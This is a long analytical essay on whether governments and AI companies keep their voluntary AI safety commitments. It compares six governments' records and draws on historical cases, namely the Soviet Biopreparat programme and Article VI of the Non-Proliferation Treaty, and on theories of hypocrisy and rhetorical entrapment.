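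A company can also keep a threshold but change where it is set. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in safety frameworks, reproduces the changelog of a document that Anthropic calls its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories in March 2026. It revised the thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons in June, and the one for automated research again in July. Anthropic said the June changes were meant to reflect the underlying threats better, which may be true. It disclosed that it had made the changes, but the earlier versions were no longer on its portal when the researchers collected the document, so a new reader could see that a threshold had changed but could not compare the old wording with the new.

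None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but Chinese developers may still test their models. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek, which did not sign at Seoul, has tested its models for self-replication and for skill at cyberattacks without disclosing the results. They also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had promised in December 2024, through a state-backed industry alliance, to assess safety before releasing a model. They can do this without publishing the results, so outsiders cannot tell how many have kept the promise.

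The governments that hosted the summits where these promises were made have not publicly checked whether they were kept. In July 2025, the British government received a written question about whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied, "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements." She added that Britain's AI Security Institute was in discussions with all major developers, and welcomed a framework Google had recently published, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a copy of the parliamentary record. She did not say whether Google had complied. Five days earlier, she had given the same answer when asked whether the technology secretary would raise the matter with Google.

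### An audit of the White House commitments

The most detailed audit of company promises concerns an earlier set. In 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of flaws, to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect unreleased model weights. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.)

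*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies. The researchers used the commitments' own words to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. They accepted only information that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents demonstrated the promised measure, and a zero if the documents fell short or the researchers found none.

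The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with at least 60% each. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company that never built one could say that it had nothing to do. Apple had less than six months between signing and the researchers' cutoff date. The 53% therefore measures the share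 of promised actions that outsiders could confirm, and the true rate of compliance could be higher. The researchers also could not tell which measures the companies would have taken without any commitments.

The study criticizes the government more than the companies. When the White House announced the commitments, it said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, but it created no mechanism to monitor the companies. Wang and colleagues suggest a simple remedy in which each company reports, six months after signing, what it did about each commitment. The White House Accord of September 2026 at least provides for an external auditor. Whether it improves on the 2023 commitments depends partly on whether anyone outside the company sees the auditor's findings.

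### Governments sign, companies build

These records are mostly about companies, but organized hypocrisy concerns states. Governments sign the AI declarations, while private companies build most of the systems. This differs from nuclear arms control, where the government that signs an agreement usually owns the weapons.

The two groups are also mostly in different countries. Of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, eleven are headquartered in the United States and three in China, and neither country signed the Call for Control. Only three are in countries that signed it at launch: Cohere in Canada, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the UAE. (The other three are Mistral in France and Naver and Samsung in South Korea.) Iceland and Latvia have no company on the list, so when their leaders call for frontier models to be tested before release, they are asking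 foreign companies to do it. These leaders may well be sincere, but signing required very little of them, and they have few opportunities to act against what they signed.

A government with developers on its territory has more to answer for, even if no official ever trains a model. There are several ways in which it can take part:

- It can own or fund the developer.
- It can buy the developer's products, for its offices or its army.
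- It can supply what the developer needs, such as land, electricity, or a license to import or export chips.
- It can leave the developer alone when it has the power to impose a rule.

According to a legal analysis cited by Zhang and colleagues, the Chinese government is at once policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator, roles that conflict with each other. In the United States, the federal government mostly licenses, supplies and buys. It made no promises of its own under the White House Accord, so an American company that broke its promises would not put the government in breach.

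The working test applies to the government's own conduct, so a company's broken promise does not automatically count against a state, but it does count if the state owns the company. Supplying power or buying a model counts only if the government had promised not to support that kind of system, or to support it only after certain tests, and none of the declarations contains such a promise. Inaction counts if the government had promised to act.

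Canada shows how hard the last case can be to judge. Its prime minister signed the Call for Control, which asks companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory" testing before deployment. Only a government can make all companies test their models, and Canada signed without a general AI law to do so. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in early 2025, and it was unlikely to return in that form, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025). Cohere, the main Canadian developer, has published a framework, but METR found no capability thresholds in it and no conditions for halting development. Canada has not broken a promise in any of this, because the Call asks companies to act and does not commit any government to pass a law.

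Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, made a similar complaint about the whole initiative. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that politicians fail to see they are losing control of the companies rather than the technology. A global agreement would take years to negotiate, he argued, while the EU and the US government could already hold developers liable under European legislation and laws against hacking. He thought the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behavior. He may overestimate how fast courts work, but his argument is a fair reply to any government that presents a new international body as the only remedy. It also applies to the European Commission, which signed the Call even though the EU has a law on frontier models.

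### Six governments

**France** has been open about wanting to build advanced AI. In February 2025, the weekend before the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron said France would receive 109 billion euros in AI investment over the coming years. He later said the money should go to education, research and data centers, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Most of it was to come from private and foreign investors, including the UAE. At the UN in September 2026, Macron called for stronger oversight of AI and the capacity to audit models independently. In the same speech, he acknowledged a global race to develop frontier models and said France intended to take part, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

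Macron gave both messages to one audience, and the Paris Call he launched in November begins by endorsing the building of advanced AI, so this does not look like Brunsson's decoupling, in which different audiences hear different things. France's record is weaker on Seoul, where it signed the ministerial statement. It then hosted the summit for which the proposals were due, so it had more influence than any other government over whether thresholds were on the agenda. Mistral, the leading French developer, also signed the Paris Call, but at METR's last count it had not published the framework it had promised for early 2025. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Call lacks enforcement power.

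**The European Union** has announced nearly twice as much investment as France, and it also has a binding law on frontier models. At the Paris summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that the EU would mobilize 200 billion euros of investment in AI. Most of that was also private money, but 20 billion euros was for "gigafactories", very large computing centers meant for training the most advanced models. The EU has since postponed some of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which the Act defines by how people use them, for example in hiring. The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models are separate, so the delay does not contradict the EU's promises about frontier AI. Companies that follow the Code of Practice must also report a cyberattack or other serious incident within days, or within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts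 critical infrastructure. This is close to the incident reporting that von der Leyen called for in September 2026.

**Britain** has a public body that tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute, and in November 2026 its prime minister offered the institute's expertise to the countries behind the Paris Call. In January 2025, the government also adopted a plan to expand the public computing capacity available to AI researchers twentyfold by 2030. Funding AI is consistent with promising tests if somebody does the tests. Britain's record is weaker on the thresholds, which it had promoted more than anyone, and on company promises, where ministers said what they expected but not what they had found. It has promised nothing on superintelligence. When asked in December 2025 to assess the risks, the government began by noting "considerable debate and uncertainty", according to Parallel Parliament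 (2025).

**China** did not sign the Call for Control, but it already has a law that resembles one of the Call's demands. Since August 2023, companies have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI that could influence public opinion. Zhang and colleagues point out that these rules mainly target content and security. To pass, a company must show, among other things, that its model upholds core socialist values and avoids discrimination. Newer documents mention catastrophic risks. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and nonbinding official guidance updated that September adds preventing loss of control as a principle.

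In a smaller case, Chinese regulators limited the state's own use of AI. OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's computer, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. Regulators then restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of concerns about data security. A national cybersecurity body had also warned that the agent could misread an instruction and delete a user's emails.

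**The United States** changed course in January 2025, when the Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and replaced it with one on sustaining American dominance. At the Paris summit a few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance said the administration wanted to create the most powerful AI model in the world. Trump had already announced Stargate at the White House, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest 500 billion dollars in American data centers. The money is private, and the government's role is mainly to remove obstacles. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," Trump told the UN in September 2026.

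These words and actions match. Individual US states have moved in the other direction. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and New York's law will impose similar requirements from January 2027. The White House issued an executive order against such state laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress. The federal and state governments therefore disagree openly, and each is acting in line with its stated position.

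**The United Arab Emirates** signed both the Seoul ministerial statement and the Call for Control. In May 2025, it and the United States announced a campus of data centers in Abu Dhabi, planned for five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Abu Dhabi company with close ties to the ruling family, is building the campus, and OpenAI is to be among the users. The campus depends on American chips, which the US government must license for export.

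The table gives a verdict for each government. "Contradiction" means the case meets all four parts of the working test. "Tension" means the conduct fits badly with the promise, but at least one part of the test is unmet or unclear.

| Government | Main promise | Conduct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Work on shared thresholds (Seoul); companies should have transparent safety protocols (Call for Control) | State research institute had published no safety framework by December 2025; five-gigawatt campus planned | Tension |
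| France | Work on shared thresholds before the Paris summit | Hosted the summit, which produced none; €109 billion of investment announced | Tension on thresholds, none on investment |
| EU | Work on shared thresholds; coordinate standards and incident reporting | Code of Practice with risk tiers and reporting deadlines; some AI Act duties postponed; €200 billion of investment announced | None |
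| Britain | Work on shared thresholds | Tests models, but produced no thresholds and no public verdict on company promises; twentyfold increase in public computing planned | Tension on thresholds, none on investment |
| China | Keep AI under human control | Mandatory assessment before release, mostly of content; state invests in AI and buys it | None |
| United States | Work on shared thresholds (under Biden) | New administration changed the policy and openly favors rapid development | None |

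In none of the six cases do a government's actions contradict its promises. This is mostly because the promises require so little, so it is weak evidence that the governments would keep a demanding one. The spending figures don't change any verdict, because no government promised to spend or build less.

The verdicts also depend on which promise each state is judged against. Most rows would show contradictions under a broader norm of slowing frontier AI, but none of the six governments has endorsed that norm in a joint declaration. The verdict on China is the least certain because outsiders know little about what Chinese developers test for or what the army is building.

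### The UAE row in full

Of the six states, the UAE comes closest to contradicting itself, because one of its developers belongs to the state. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research center of the Abu Dhabi government, builds the Falcon language models and signed the Seoul company commitments. The UAE therefore cannot use the usual defense that the government signs commitments while someone else builds the models.

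The government mostly did profess a norm in definite terms. In September 2026, the UAE's foreign minister signed the Call for Control, which demands that companies develop transparent safety protocols. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a protocol. The Call is addressed to companies, and a government could argue that a research institute isn't one, but that argument is weak for an institute that had signed a list of company commitments.

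The UAE's conduct probably contradicts the norm. The institute had promised a framework by February 2025 and had not published one by December. If it still has none, the UAE is asking the world's developers for something its own developer does not provide. In the institute's defense, the Seoul commitments concern frontier models, and the Falcon models have generally been smaller and less capable than the leading American and Chinese ones, so they may pose no severe risk for a framework to address. But the institute knew what it was building when it signed, and it could have largely kept its promise by publishing a short document explaining why its models fell below any dangerous threshold.

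Compliance was possible. G42, in the same city, has published a framework that includes thresholds for biological and cyber threats and conditions for halting development. A government that can plan a five-gigawatt campus also has the resources for its institute to write such a framework.

The case fails on the fourth part because the pattern has not yet lasted, so the verdict is tension. The institute's failure goes back to February 2025, but the government endorsed the Call only in September 2026, about ten weeks before the start of December. The government's earlier promise, at Seoul, was to work on thresholds with other states and did not mention the institute's framework.

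The campus does not put the UAE in contradiction with its commitments, since it never promised to build fewer data centers. The tension would become a contradiction if the UAE kept endorsing safety protocols for another year or two and its own institute still hadn't published one.

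## The case that endorsement is cover for continued development

Skeptics argue that few governments have broken their commitments on AI because they signed only those they could keep while still developing it. Governments can then point to their signatures when asked what they are doing about the risks. If the skeptics are right, a state that endorsed a taboo on superintelligence would keep developing AI much as before, and would meet less resistance than if it had said nothing.

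### Why self-interested states talk about duty

Posner and Goldsmith (2000) argue in *Moral and Legal Rhetoric in International Relations* that purely self-interested states would still talk about duty. They would do so to deflect suspicion that they are unstable at home or hostile abroad. They would also find the language of obligation useful for coordinating when a common rule would benefit all of them. This is a reply to some critics of realism, who reason that if governments cared only about power and wealth, nobody would believe their talk of duty and they would presumably stop bothering with it. These critics conclude that states must care about norms after all.

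States have reason to endorse restraint to avoid suspicion, even if everyone knows that endorsements are easy to make. Suppose, for illustration, that other governments see a 60% chance that a certain state is a trustworthy partner. Trustworthy and untrustworthy states make the same speeches, so hearing one leaves the estimate at 60%. But a state that stayed silent would stand out, and the estimate might fall to 20%. A state will therefore speak whenever the drawbacks of speaking are smaller than the value of being rated at 60% rather than 20%. The same reasoning applies to an untrustworthy state, so it speaks too. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, in which everyone sends the same signal and the signal carries no information.

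A long list of signatures on an AI declaration could therefore appear whether all of the signatories intended to change something or none did, so the model can't show that any particular government is insincere. Goldsmith and Posner later developed their argument in a book, *The Limits of International Law*, and critics complained that its case studies were largely conjecture about decision-makers' motives. Scharf, an American law professor, tried to fill the gap by discussing past crises with all ten living former legal advisers to the US State Department. The advisers are good witnesses to which legal arguments officials made, but weaker witnesses to whether those arguments changed a decision, since few lawyers like to think their advice made no difference.

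In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), the political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that institutions mostly reflect the existing distribution of power and have little effect of their own on whether states fight or cooperate. In his account, states worry about both cheating and relative gains, so a deal that benefits both sides can still be bad for the side that benefits less. A government that reasons this way would sign an AI declaration only if signing did not weaken its position relative to rivals. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer adds that American leaders use moral language in public because Americans dislike talk of power politics, but reason about power in private.

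His theory fits the AI declarations fairly well, since the more demanding texts have tended to lose the support of the United States, China or both. But Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin, replying to him in 1995, pointed out that if institutions hardly matter, it is odd that governments invest so much in them. One answer is that institutions give governments cover, which is a benefit other than restraint.

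Michael Lipson's account of UN peacekeeping explains how hypocrisy can arise without anyone intending to deceive. Peacekeepers are supposed to have the consent of the warring parties, stay impartial and use force only in self-defense, yet sometimes they can protect civilians only by taking sides. The UN has to satisfy supporters of each demand, so it develops separate structures and processes for them. Lipson expects this most in organizations that exist largely to represent conflicting views and have no agreed measure of success. AI summits meet both conditions, because governments with very different views attend and have no agreed test of human control. Lipson presents his case study as a plausibility probe, a first check on whether a theory is worth pursuing, so it is modest evidence that the theory holds elsewhere.

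### Four ways a signature can shield development

A signature can satisfy the public, much as Brunsson's council for gender equality reassured people who might have pressed for action. A law would cost companies money and might drive investment abroad, whereas a declaration takes a few weeks of diplomacy. Once leaders have signed one, public pressure falls, and parliament never writes the law. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this displacement in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*. He also describes a different effect on specialists, who know that the declarations protect nobody but spend their limited time on advisory panels and drafting sessions. When they ask for binding rules, officials tell them that governance is already in progress.

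French public demand for AI rules has survived several years of declarations, however. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* discusses a survey in which only 8% of French respondents wanted to speed AI up. Large majorities across the political spectrum supported international red lines, mandatory independent audits, stronger liability and compulsory incident reporting. The declarations may still have made politicians less afraid to ignore that demand, but an opinion survey can't show this.

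Signing can also lend a government legitimacy by making it and its AI projects look more responsible, which helps it attract partners and investors. As Floridi notes, governments give up nothing by taking part and risk their reputations by refusing. Canada may be an example. It signed the Paris Call in November 2026, shortly after Prime Minister Mark Carney had announced a $1.6 billion public investment in Cohere, the country's main developer of AI models. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes him explaining that Canada was building AI "right here in the right way." The declaration helps support his claim that Canada was building it "in the right way", but nobody has shown that it helped the investment, which Carney had announced first.

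Floridi's main thesis creates a difficulty for this mechanism. He argues that declarations lose credibility as they multiply, just as money loses value when a central bank prints too much of it. If so, each new signature should add less legitimacy than the last. He answers that informed people grow skeptical while the general public, seeing so much activity, grows more confident. That is plausible, but he cites no survey that measures it.

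Signing might also make rivals and critics less wary, but only if they are naive or the government offers evidence beyond its word. A rival decides how fast to build and how closely to watch partly by estimating what the other side is doing, so a signatory gains time if its endorsement lowers that estimate. But the skeptics' own theory describes a pooling equilibrium, in which governments endorse restraint whether or not they intend to practice it. A careful rival therefore learns nothing from an endorsement, which can keep suspicion from rising but can't reduce it.

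Lastly, a declaration can take up time that governments might have spent negotiating binding rules, since summits and officials who can negotiate on AI are both limited in number. Once a voluntary text exists, the next meeting discusses how to extend it, and anyone who proposes a treaty is told that the existing process needs time. The Paris summit of February 2025 fits this description. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Olson that it should have turned the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul into requirements for companies to test their models and share the results. Instead, leaders negotiated a new statement, mostly about economic opportunity. They might have refused to write binding rules even if they had had nothing else to discuss.

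That uncertainty affects all four mechanisms. Each depends on a claim about what would have happened without the endorsement, which nobody has observed.

### Planned and unplanned cover

A leader may deliberately use a promise of restraint to protect an AI project, like Krasner's calculating ruler. Cover can also arise without design, which is closer to Brunsson's account, when each ministry does its own job and no official is responsible for comparing the results. If critics then complain about a new data center, the economics minister can cite the declaration that the foreign minister signed, even if neither had thought of it as cover before.

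Floridi similarly distinguishes two cases. In one, institutions each issue principles to show that they are relevant, and together produce an excess that none of them wanted. In the other, powerful actors keep the rules weak on purpose. He observes that both cases result in identical documents, so a reader who has only the declaration can't tell whether powerful actors kept the rules weak on purpose.

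Carney, like Macron, himself announced AI investment and endorsed a safety declaration, so Canada's case doesn't look like a split between ministries either. But he did both openly and had not promised to stop building AI, so his actions don't show deliberate deception.

### Biopreparat

The clearest case of deliberate cover is the Soviet Union's support for the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It also joined the United States and Britain as one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official text and records.

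In 1973 and 1974, after signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization that made medicines and vaccines. It did make some, but it also carried out much of the research and development for a weapons program larger and more sophisticated than any the country had before the ban. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said it employed more than 30,000 people at some 40 sites, with tens of thousands more working on biological weapons elsewhere. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, was built to produce about 300 tons of anthrax in less than a year if war came.

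Features of the Biological Weapons Convention made it easier for the Soviet Union to endorse the ban and keep developing weapons. The treaty lets states keep dangerous microbes for vaccines and other peaceful uses, so whether work on them is legal depends on its purpose. The same fermenter could make medicine or the contents of a bomb. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and a state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

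In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, but Western experts disagreed about what had happened. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, thought the Soviet account plausible, but he later led the research that disproved it.

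People who left the program exposed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described what he had worked on. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied everything and kept them away from some of the equipment. Alibek left in 1992, the same year Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program and ordered it to end. Russia also agreed to allow visits to its military laboratories, but these never took place.

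This case passes all four parts of the working test for organized hypocrisy, and the pattern lasted more than 15 years. The leaders also lied, since they knew about both the treaty and the program.

The evidence that the treaty helped the program is more mixed. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, so the Soviet signature did not trick the United States into disarming. The treaty did not end suspicion, but it probably made cheating harder to believe, and it left other governments few ways to act on their suspicions. But the Soviet Union had to hide thousands of scientists behind a pharmaceutical company, which an open program would not have required. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. He changed his mind in late 1991, when he toured old American facilities and found no weapons program.

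### Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, shows how a gap between states' commitments and their conduct can persist openly. Most members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty recognized five states that already had them: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Article VI commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament.

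More than half a century later, all five still have their weapons and are modernizing them. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, bombers and submarines at the same time. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile in 2021. China had about 600 warheads by 2025, roughly double its total five years earlier. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

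The nuclear powers can point to a fall in the world's warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. Most of the cuts came from American and Soviet or Russian decisions around the end of the Cold War, when both countries had strategic and financial reasons to make them, so it is hard to credit Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The article's wording also gives the nuclear powers a defense, because it commits them to negotiate in good faith but sets no deadline for disarmament. Whether modernization contradicts that commitment is disputed. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must conclude such negotiations as well as start them, which makes the defense harder to sustain.

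The disarmament norm survives because each group of states has a use for it. The five nuclear states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty want other countries to keep their promise not to build bombs, so they can't openly repudiate their own commitment to pursue disarmament. Countries without the bomb use that commitment, in Article VI, to press the five to disarm. They agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and in 2000 they obtained an "unequivocal undertaking" from the five to eliminate their arsenals. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested bombs, took nuclear-armed states to court in 2014, but the judges dismissed the cases without ruling on whether anyone had broken the disarmament duty. A separate treaty banning nuclear weapons came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

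A skeptic would say that Article VI has legitimized five nuclear arsenals and given critics a conference every five years at which to complain. It looks more like cover that nobody planned than Biopreparat does, because diplomats report on disarmament at these conferences while other departments order missiles, and everybody can see both. But the case doesn't show that other states would have forced the five to disarm without Article VI, since they had little power to do so.

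A superintelligence taboo could fail in two ways. A government might hide a forbidden project inside a permitted one, as the Soviet Union did. Or it might build openly and insist that each new system was still below the threshold for superintelligence, while diplomats spent years discussing where that threshold should be. Building openly would be easier because it would not require secrecy.

### Critics of the 2026 declarations

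AlgorithmWatch welcomed the aim of the September 2026 Call for Control but warned of a time-consuming sham solution, cash.ch reports. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, objected that a global agreement would take years and proposed enforcing existing laws instead. His objection is a form of the argument that long negotiations can crowd out other action.

A week before the Call, Spielkamp published a commentary, *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* (2026) ("Artificial intelligence is not a natural event"), after Anthropic and OpenAI had again warned that AI could get out of control. He argued that the real loss of control would come if politicians and journalists repeated their warnings, because people who think of AI as something like a storm ask for protection from it and stop asking which company made it. The leaders who signed the Call cited warnings from company executives,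 but they also asked for mandatory tests of those companies' models, so they had not entirely adopted the companies' point of view.

CeSIA, the French AI safety group that thinks the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, also says that voluntary principles are bound to be abandoned, circumvented or ignored. It makes this argument in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). The title refers to the New Delhi summit's seven working groups, which were called chakras. CeSIA wants an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, with the power to set common red lines and verify that states and companies respect them.

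The two groups therefore disagree about the remedy. CeSIA wants the kind of global agreement that Spielkamp considers too slow, and the Call's signatories have at least asked UN members to explore a body of this kind. CeSIA will have been too pessimistic about voluntary texts if that request leads to one, but Spielkamp will have been right about the lost years if the talks continue and no such body is created.

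Floridi offers a way to judge this early. He separates soft law that leads toward binding rules from soft law that replaces them, and looks for four features:

- a date for reviewing or ending the text
- a stated plan for a binding agreement, with a timeline
- specific duties for identifiable actors
- some monitoring or reporting

He concludes that a text with none of the four is almost certainly a substitute for binding rules, and puts the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul, the 2025 Paris summit and New Delhi in that category. This is a little harsh on Seoul, where ministers set a target date for proposals on thresholds, though they missed it.

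The Call for Control does poorly on his list. It has no review date or monitoring, it addresses companies and governments in general, and it suggests an institution without giving a timeline for creating it. The Paris Call does better because its signatories agreed to publish evaluation results in a common repository, which is a form of reporting, and divided some duties between developers and policymakers. It still has no review date and no plan for a binding agreement.

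The declarations also show signs of repetition. The Paris Call, as published by the Élysée, says that earlier efforts "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation" and names five, including the Seoul company commitments and the Call for Control. The September signatories had asked UN members to explore an institution. Seven weeks later, the Paris signatories promised to study a mechanism for cooperating on incidents, according to ABC Color. Seven weeks is too short to expect results, so this could be the start of steady work or of another round of declarations.

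Floridi concedes that non-binding texts sometimes lead to law. European data-protection law grew out of decades of voluntary frameworks, and the EU's AI Act drew on earlier statements of principle. He thinks international AI governance lacks the conditions that made this possible, including a dominant regulator and a clearly defined subject. He says he would be proved wrong by evidence that successive declarations had made a binding agreement more likely. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris Call, but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up.

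### Why some states refuse to sign

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in 2025, although few actions would have contradicted it, and the United States has joined neither of the 2026 calls. These refusals suggest that signing has drawbacks or effects, since otherwise every government would sign everything.

The United States has also declined to back a more practical measure, a G7 group that would have tested advanced models and shared information about risks and incidents. According to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative*, which relays a report by Politico Europe, the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held two ministerial meetings in September and October 2026 to set up the group. The United States would not join the other six members in a joint statement and asked to wait for the results of its own assessment. An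 anonymous White House official called the plan vague and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. France could only publish a summary in its own name, and it intends to try again in December.

Skeptics can easily explain the G7 refusal. A testing group would have had work to do, so joining it would have meant more than signing a text. Mearsheimer would expect a leading power to avoid a body that might give others a say over its most valuable technology.

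The refusals to sign the Paris summit's statement are harder to explain this way, since it required almost nothing. Skeptics can reply that the Trump administration tells its supporters it will not let foreigners or regulators hold back American AI, and that signing even an empty text would have weakened that message. On this view, refusing to sign was also talk, aimed at a different audience. Britain's complaint that the statement lacked practical clarity could also be a way to look serious about safety without promising anything.

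This reply supports the claim that a signature is poor evidence of restraint, but not the claim that signing has no consequences for a government, because a government can lose support by signing. Officials may also refuse to sign because they fear that critics, courts or other governments will later use a harmless-looking text against them. Skeptics can't easily accept this reason, because a government that refused for it would be treating words as a possible constraint. The White House has not given it as its reason for any of these refusals.

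## The case that endorsement constrains states over time

A government that endorses a norm insincerely may still find it harder to violate later, because others can quote its words back at it. If so, a superintelligence taboo that states first adopt as cover could gradually limit what they build. Scholars of constitutions, the European Union and human rights have each described a way in which insincere statements come to constrain the people who make them.

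### Elster: arguing from principle

Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist who studied how assemblies write constitutions, noticed that people who want something for themselves usually have to argue in public that it would benefit everyone. *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* gives the example of electoral law. Large parties prefer majority voting, which favors them, but they defend it as good for stable government. Small parties want proportional elections and defend them as good for broad representation.

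Stating a principle can commit a speaker to more than they wanted. A small party that has praised broad representation for years will look foolish if it grows and then demands majority voting. Elster calls this the civilizing force of hypocrisy, and in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000) he looks for it in the American convention of 1787 and the French assembly of 1789–1791. In *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, Damele explains that for Elster the effect depends on publicity, since a large audience makes it harder to back down from a principle.

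The Americans met in secret because, as James Madison said later, members who had committed themselves in public would have felt bound to keep their positions for the sake of consistency. The French met in public, and the radicals insisted on recording each delegate's vote so that they could circulate the names of their opponents in Paris. According to Elster, many delegates spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear, which did much to defeat proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto. Publicity therefore changed what the assembly decided as well as what its members said. But the delegates feared a crowd, and foreign ministries face no such threat when they sign AI declarations.

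Some theorists make the stronger claim that people who keep praising the common good end up caring about it. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) sets out this claim but is wary of one explanation for it, that people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already said. People who change their minds for that reason haven't been persuaded by an argument. Entrapment can work without a change of heart because it requires only that retreat be embarrassing.

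Speakers can avoid the embarrassment by agreeing on words that mean different things to different people. When Italy wrote its constitution in 1946 and 1947, the Christian Democrats wanted it to rule out divorce and the Communists did not. Damele describes how they agreed to call the family a "natural society", which each side could interpret as it liked. States could use "human control" of AI in the same way.

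Elster adds that appeals to the public interest would be pointless if nobody cared about it. An AI declaration can therefore embarrass a government only if some of its audience wants restraint. The French survey that found large majorities in favor of red lines suggests that France, at least, has such an audience.

### Schimmelfennig: rhetorical entrapment

Rhetorical entrapment occurs when a government follows a norm it would rather ignore because its earlier statements would make refusal too damaging. Schimmelfennig uses the idea in *The Community Trap* to explain why the EU opened membership talks with the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia in March 1998.

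In the early 1990s, most of the twelve member governments did not want to commit themselves to admitting new members. Only Britain, Denmark and Germany pressed for an early and firm promise of membership. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose EU money to poorer newcomers, and France had reason to fear that Germany would gain influence. The candidates had little to bargain with. Most of them did between 40% and 65% of their trade with the EU, but they accounted for no more than about 5% of its members' external trade. The EU at first offered them association agreements, which brought closer trade without membership.

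The candidates and their supporters then cited Western Europe's statements from the Cold War. The 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community called on other European peoples who shared its ideals to join, and it allowed any European state to apply. Western leaders repeated this invitation for decades without expecting to have to act on it, because the Soviet Union would never have let Poland or Hungary accept. After 1989, they might have to. Eastern governments quoted the old speeches and treated a summit declaration about overcoming Europe's divisions as a promise of membership, though it did not mention membership.

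Reluctant governments could not openly refuse to enlarge the European Community without seeming to abandon the principles on which they had founded it. They stopped objecting in public, while the European Commission and the governments that favored enlargement moved it forward. Eight Central and Eastern European countries joined the European Union in 2004.

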